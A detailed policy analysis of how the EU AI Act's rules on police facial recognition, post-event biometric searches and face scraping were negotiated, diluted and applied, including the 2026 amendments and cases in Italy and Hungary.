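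The legal scholars Karen Yeung and Wenlong Li compared the older trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice and concluded that none had produced clear evidence that the technology helped catch suspects in practice, according to Computer Weekly's *Police facial recognition trials show little evidence of benefits*. The Met replied that its early testing had been limited and that results improved with experience. Its later arrest figures support the claim that it got better at finding people, but not the broader claim that the cameras reduce crime.

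The claim that biometric surveillance deters protest had even less data to support it. The EDPB and EDPS said that losing anonymity directly deters people from protesting, and Jakubowska wrote that research had proven a severe chilling effect, but she named no study. She also pointed to Hong Kong and Russia, where authorities had used biometric data to frighten pro-democracy protesters. South Wales Police used live facial recognition at a peaceful protest against the arms trade during its trials between 2017 and 2020. These cases show that police can use the technology against protesters, but not how many people in the EU it would deter from protesting.

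The Met cites a late-2024 survey in which 84% of respondents supported using the technology to find serious offenders, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. Majority support doesn't answer the objection that the cameras might make a small minority afraid to demonstrate. That argument is plausible and supports caution, but it isn't an established finding, and the harm would be hard to detect because people who stay away don't appear in camera statistics.

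### Was it consistent to treat recordings more leniently?

The EDPB and EDPS argued that a delay between recording people and identifying them offers little protection, because a system can identify thousands of people within a few hours. Using post remote biometric identification (RBI) on footage of a political protest could deter people from attending, just as live RBI could. It may deter them more, because someone who sees no police van on the day cannot rule out a search of the footage months later.

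There are reasons to treat recordings differently from live footage. A crime has already happened, so a judge has something specific to assess, and investigators have time to check a match before acting on it. Amendment 41 itself mentioned the limited opportunity for checks as a particular danger of live systems.

The Parliament allowed a "targeted search" of recorded footage without distinguishing between two ways police might use the recording. They might take an unknown attacker's face from the footage and compare it with their own photographs. This need not identify any bystanders, so the Parliament's leniency seems justified here. Or they might take a known suspect's photograph and look for him among everyone who passed through a station. The software then has to compare every face, as it would in a live search, so allowing this use is difficult to reconcile with a total ban on live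 searches.

Later evidence from Britain also undermines the idea that mistakes matter less with recordings. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of another NPL test describes a tool that police use around 25,000 times a month to compare images from CCTV, phones and other sources with about 19 million custody photographs. When the right person was in the database, the tool returned a match over 99% of the time, but in some circumstances it was more likely to include innocent people from certain groups in its results.

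Quinn, on the technology site Digit, gives false positive rates of 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. An entry in the AI Incident Database shows that these rates applied at a lower setting, so they do not describe every police search. But Wilding and Boffey found in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier.

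The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm and says that trained staff check every match, but such checks do not always work. Wilding and Booth describe how police arrested a man for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another person of South Asian heritage. Members could not have known most of this in 2023, but the form of facial recognition they left open has the worse record of error, on the British evidence.

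Live and recorded searches are also becoming harder to distinguish. The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition as an intelligence-led approach to tackling crime hotspots* (2026) describes a Metropolitan Police project that uses recordings and local intelligence to identify repeat offenders for "timely, targeted enforcement". The College rates the practice "Untested". The Parliament's text would have prevented such general searches unless police could tie them to a specific listed crime.

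### Why did scraping meet so little resistance?

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of pictures of faces from the internet. A customer uploads a photograph, and the software returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. Both objections to facial recognition apply to it, because anyone with a picture online may be in the database without being suspected of anything, and a database that large contains many lookalikes.

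European police had less to lose from the ban on scraping than from the other bans, because they could keep their cameras and their own custody photographs. The EPP's June amendments sought exceptions for live searches, but not for scraping. There is a serious argument for an exception for scraping too, since a scraped database might identify a child in abuse images who is not in any police database. But the exception would require keeping pictures of millions of uninvolved people permanently available, which is much harder to present as a limited search than switching on a station's cameras for an hour.

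Members were also banning a practice that regulators had already found unlawful. The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 under existing law. The EDPB and EDPS had gone further than the Parliament's clause, which targeted the building of databases. Their opinion asked for a ban on large-scale identification online, because they did not think such identification could meet the tests of necessity and proportionality.

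The fines have continued, with limited effect. France added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 because Clearview had not shown that it was complying, and the Dutch authority fined the company €30.5 million in September 2024. Clearview maintains that EU data protection law does not apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. It won a similar argument before a British tribunal in 2023, but a higher tribunal ruled for the regulator in October 2025. That month the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, hoping to hold individuals liable where fines on the company had failed.

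## How much of the ban survived?

Only the ban on scraping became law almost as the Parliament had written it. The final Act lets police use live remote biometric identification (RBI) for three purposes if national law permits it, and the ban on live RBI does not apply to shops or stadiums. Searching recordings is lawful, although the Act will require police to get approval for some of those searches, but not before December 2027.

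### What national governments wanted

National governments settled their position on 6 December 2022, six months before the Parliament voted. They adopted it unanimously, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). This note came from the Spanish presidency, which led the Council's side of the talks in the second half of 2023.

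The Council wanted to widen the Commission's three exceptions for live searches. CDT, a digital rights organisation, found that the Council's text would have let police look for suspects in any offence carrying a sentence of at least five years. The text also added threats to critical infrastructure and to health as grounds for a search. heise's *AI Regulation* reported that officers could have used the technology on anyone who refused to identify themselves during a check or could not prove who they were. Prisons and border control areas would not have counted as publicly accessible, so the ban would not have applied there.

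A year later, governments were asking for narrower exceptions. *The Member States' Wish List*, an article by Henning on the German news site netzpolitik.org, published the text that the Council put forward during the last round of talks. The text kept exceptions for victims, threats and suspects, but limited the search for suspects to 19 kinds of crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It dropped the five-year rule and the clauses on infrastructure and health. "Wish list" is a slightly unfair name for this part, because a note in the draft describes it as based on discussions with the other institutions.

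Governments conceded much less on remote biometric identification from recordings (post RBI). They wanted to treat it only as high-risk, so police could have used it without a judge's approval or a link to a serious crime. Users would only have had to notify two regulators that they were deploying such a system.

The Council accepted the Parliament's ban on scraping almost word for word. Its draft added "in line with EU data protection law" in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have not settled. The final Act left out the phrase, which a company might have read as permission for any scraping that complied with data protection law.

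### Six months of trilogues

The first trilogue took place on 14 June 2023, immediately after the plenary vote. Negotiators spent the summer mostly on less controversial parts of the law. In mid-October the presidency was still offering "landing zones" on the prohibitions, meaning possible compromises without drafted wording. It planned the decisive drafting for a trilogue on 6 December.

By then, the Parliament's negotiators were moving away from a total ban. Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook’s law enforcement section* describes a counter-proposal from the two co-rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, that allowed targeted searches for specific victims. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that the Parliament was seriously considering allowing limited live RBI in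 return for concessions elsewhere.

*France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on minutes of meetings between national ambassadors. It reports that in late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary were still pushing for a longer list of crimes, while Greece demanded an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones.

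The last trilogue began on the afternoon of 6 December and paused after 22 hours. Negotiators had provisionally agreed on rules for the large models behind systems such as ChatGPT, but not on policing. An official who was there told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators had not started on the prohibitions until six the next morning. The talks resumed on 8 December, and Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported that negotiators spent that day on safeguards for police use of RBI.

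The Parliament's side had split over the Council's text. Henning, relaying Euractiv, wrote that Tudorache and Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish president of the S&D group, seemed to have supported the Council's demands at least temporarily. García Pérez's party was in government in Madrid and wanted to present a successful deal. Benifei, also in the S&D, opposed the demands. This account is second-hand, and the demands also covered emotion recognition and sorting people by race or religion, so it does not establish that Tudorache accepted the Council's wording on facial recognition. Still, he was apparently readier than Benifei to settle for much less than the wider ban he had promised campaigners in 2022.

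Benifei was also willing to accept less than a total ban. Minutes before the last trilogue, he told an event organised by Eunews (2023) that the Parliament would have to make "some openings" to the Council's requests for exceptions. In return, he wanted independent supervision so that the state would not be checking its own compliance. By that point, the two co-rapporteurs seem to have disagreed about how many exceptions to allow and on what terms.

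The Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions, and the institutions reached a deal late on 8 December. The deal banned sorting people by sensitive characteristics. It also banned emotion recognition at work and in education, but police and border guards could still use it. This looks much like the trade Biometric Update had described.

### What became law

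The Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The dates in the last column reflect a delay the EU agreed to in 2026.

| Measure | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time RBI, Article 5(1)(h) | Ban for all users, no exceptions | Ban for law enforcement only, with three exceptions that each country may adopt | 2 February 2025 |
| Post RBI, Article 26(10) | Ban, except police searches for a listed crime with a judge's prior approval | Lawful; police need approval within 48 hours to search for a suspect or convict, but not to identify a suspect initially | 2 December 2027 |
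| Untargeted scraping, Article 5(1)(e) | Ban, no exceptions | Ban, no exceptions | 2 February 2025 |

The negotiators restored the words "for the purpose of law enforcement" to the clause on live RBI, so supermarkets and football clubs are outside the ban, as they were in the Commission's proposal. This may be the biggest loss, since private companies run many of the cameras in places open to the public.

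The three exceptions for police are narrower than those the Commission proposed in 2021. The first covers victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, as well as missing people, whom the Parliament had narrowly voted to leave out. The second covers terrorist attacks and imminent threats to life or physical safety. The third lets police look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime, half the Commission's 32, and the crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods were on the Council's December list but not on the final one. "Environmental crime" stayed, but the list does not define it.

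A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use (European Commission, *Recital 35*). In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop and delete the data (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 35 Authorisation obligation*). The final rule sets a shorter deadline than the Council's draft, which allowed 48 hours, but drops the draft's requirement that a judge approve every use.

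Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and notify two regulators. Douwe Korff, a professor of international law whose analysis appears in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*, doubted that the notification would achieve much. The Act does not require police to send it when they ask for authorisation, so regulators may learn of a search only afterwards. Police can also withhold sensitive operational data.

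As in the Commission's proposal, each exception applies only in countries that have passed a law adopting it. In countries without such a law, the ban on live RBI by police is as complete as the one the Parliament voted for. Countries can also adopt stricter rules than the Act, as the Commission reminded them in early 2024.

The Act also does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, whoever uses them. France told the other ambassadors in November 2022 that this exclusion must stay "at all costs", and a source on the Parliament's side told Maggiore and colleagues that it was one of the toughest battles and "we lost it". Maggiore and colleagues warn that police could now freely monitor climate demonstrations by citing national security, which is probably an overstatement. They also cite rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice interpreted the national security exception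 very restrictively, and a police force investigating ordinary offences at a march would struggle to show that it was using a system exclusively for national security. The risk is greater with intelligence services, whose work outsiders can rarely inspect.

### The rules on recordings

The Parliament lost the most on post RBI. Its text banned the practice with one exception, but the final Act permits it with conditions. The main condition is that police searching for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence must get approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. The Act, as reproduced by SpringLex (2024), exempts from this requirement "the initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence.

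If a shop's camera records a man stabbing another customer, the final Act lets police compare his face with their own photographs without approval, because they are trying to find out who he is. Once they have a name, they need approval to search a week of station footage for him. The Parliament's text did not distinguish between these two kinds of search, so the final Act is better drafted on this point, although the exemption for identifying suspects probably covers a large share of everyday police searches.

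The expanded category of crimes is harder to defend. In its press release announcing the deal, the European Parliament said that police could use post RBI only to look for people convicted or suspected of "a serious crime", and that RBI would need prior judicial authorisation. Article 26(10) refers to "a criminal offence", which includes shoplifting, and lets police ask for approval afterwards. Either the press release overstated the safeguards or the wording changed in the technical meetings that followed.

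Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had negotiated for the Parliament, blamed the Spanish presidency. In January 2024 she said that the final text no longer matched the trilogue agreement on crucial points (Table.Media, *AI Act*, 2024). Her party objected most to the rules on biometric recognition in public.

According to a recital reproduced in DATUREX (2024), police should not use post RBI for indiscriminate surveillance or to get around the limits on live searches. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. A judge could rely on this one against a police force that recorded a crowd and ran the search an hour later, but only if someone found out and brought a case.

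### Was it a good deal?

After the deal, Tudorache said the Act offered "strong safeguards" against abuses of technology by public authorities, and Benifei credited the Parliament's resilience with protecting rights and freedoms. The Commission likewise said in a statement that it did not want "any mass surveillance in Europe" (European Commission, 2023).

Amnesty International's *EU* accused all three institutions of approving "dystopian digital surveillance". It argued that no safeguards can prevent the harm facial recognition does, citing its research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. Police in those places were not bound by the Act's conditions, so the research is better evidence about unrestricted use than about searches that a judge must approve. Amnesty also criticised the failure to ban EU companies from exporting systems that the EU forbids, a ban the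 Parliament had sought in June.

EDRi's objection was more legal. *The future of our fight against biometric mass surveillance* (2024) called the bans "full of holes" and said that no EU country had ever explicitly allowed live facial recognition in public, so the Act might legitimise it. Reclaim Your Face's *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* likewise argued that the EU was setting conditions for these systems for the first time.

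A minister who wants live facial recognition can now present it as something EU law provides for and copy the Act's list of purposes. But the Act does not itself authorise any police force to scan faces, and existing data protection law already allowed this only where strictly necessary. EDRi saw an opportunity for campaigners to fight the exceptions again in each national parliament, though that would depend on whether governments tried to use them.

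### From February 2025 to the 2026 amendments

The bans on scraping and live RBI took effect on 2 February 2025. Two days later the Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The 135-page document is not binding, as Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* points out, although regulators are likely to follow it. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission wanted the Act's exclusions, including the one for national security, to be read narrowly. That reading is narrower than the one Maggiore and colleagues feared, but only a court can make it binding.

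*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 as part of a package meant to simplify the EU's digital rules. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the bans on scraping and live RBI.

The amendments did not change the wording of Article 26(10) either, but they postponed the duty to get approval for searches of recordings from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, together with most other rules for high-risk systems. Legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. It is unclear why either problem should delay this duty, which mainly requires police to ask a judge for approval.

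The wait may be longer for many police forces. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under the amended text, a system counts as already on the market if a single unit of the same type and model was on the market by then. So a police force could apparently buy an existing search tool in 2028 and use it for two years before the Act required any approval. National law and data protection law would still apply, and may already require a judge's approval in some countries.

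### Italy's decree

Italy tested the Act's exceptions for police in the summer of 2026 with a draft legislative decree to put the Act into national law. The July draft widened police use of facial recognition, according to *Riconoscimento facciale, come cambiano i controlli di polizia* (Posci, 2026). The cabinet adopts such decrees under powers delegated by parliament, after committees give their opinions.

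The Commission objected publicly. A spokesperson said it did not want AI used to monitor where people go every day in publicly accessible spaces, and called this "a clear ban", Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026) reported on 30 July. Government sources in Italy replied that the country would continue to respect EU law, starting with the AI Act. The same day, the EU affairs committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the draft. Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026) attributed the postponement to criticism from the opposition.

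Neither statement settled whether the draft was lawful. The spokesperson's description left out the exceptions, which Magenta (2026), in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale*, set out alongside the warning. The government's promise to respect the Act left the question open because the Act allows a country to adopt those exceptions. The draft's legality depended on whether it stayed within the permitted purposes and required approval for each use.

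The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August, five days after the committee postponed its vote. The amendments added safeguards but kept the system's basic design. Both a prosecutor and a judge must check each request, police may not keep a permanent biometric archive, and images must be deleted after seven days, according to *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (il Giornale, 2026). *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (Vinciguerra, 2026) adds that the data protection authority gained a stronger role and that the government further narrowed the use of facial recognition after a crime.

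The double check goes beyond the Act, which would accept a single independent authority. The Commission's warning probably contributed to it, since Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the changes came after the warning. But Brothers of Italy and Forza Italia, the two largest governing parties that disagreed over the draft, had also argued in public for a week, and the opposition was fighting the draft too. The Parliament's 2023 text would have left nothing to negotiate about live searches, because it banned them.

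### Hungary and banned marches

In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned assemblies that break the country's law against showing homosexuality to minors, a measure aimed at Budapest Pride. It also let police use facial recognition to identify participants, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Identifying marchers live would breach the AI Act, since attending a banned march is a minor offence, not one of the 16 listed crimes.

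The law is much less clear if police photograph the crowd and identify people the next day. That is post RBI, so the ban does not cover it, and the conditions in Article 26(10) do not yet apply. A marcher would have to rely on data protection law and the right to protest. The Parliament's text would have ruled out such a search, because attending a march is not a serious cross-border crime.
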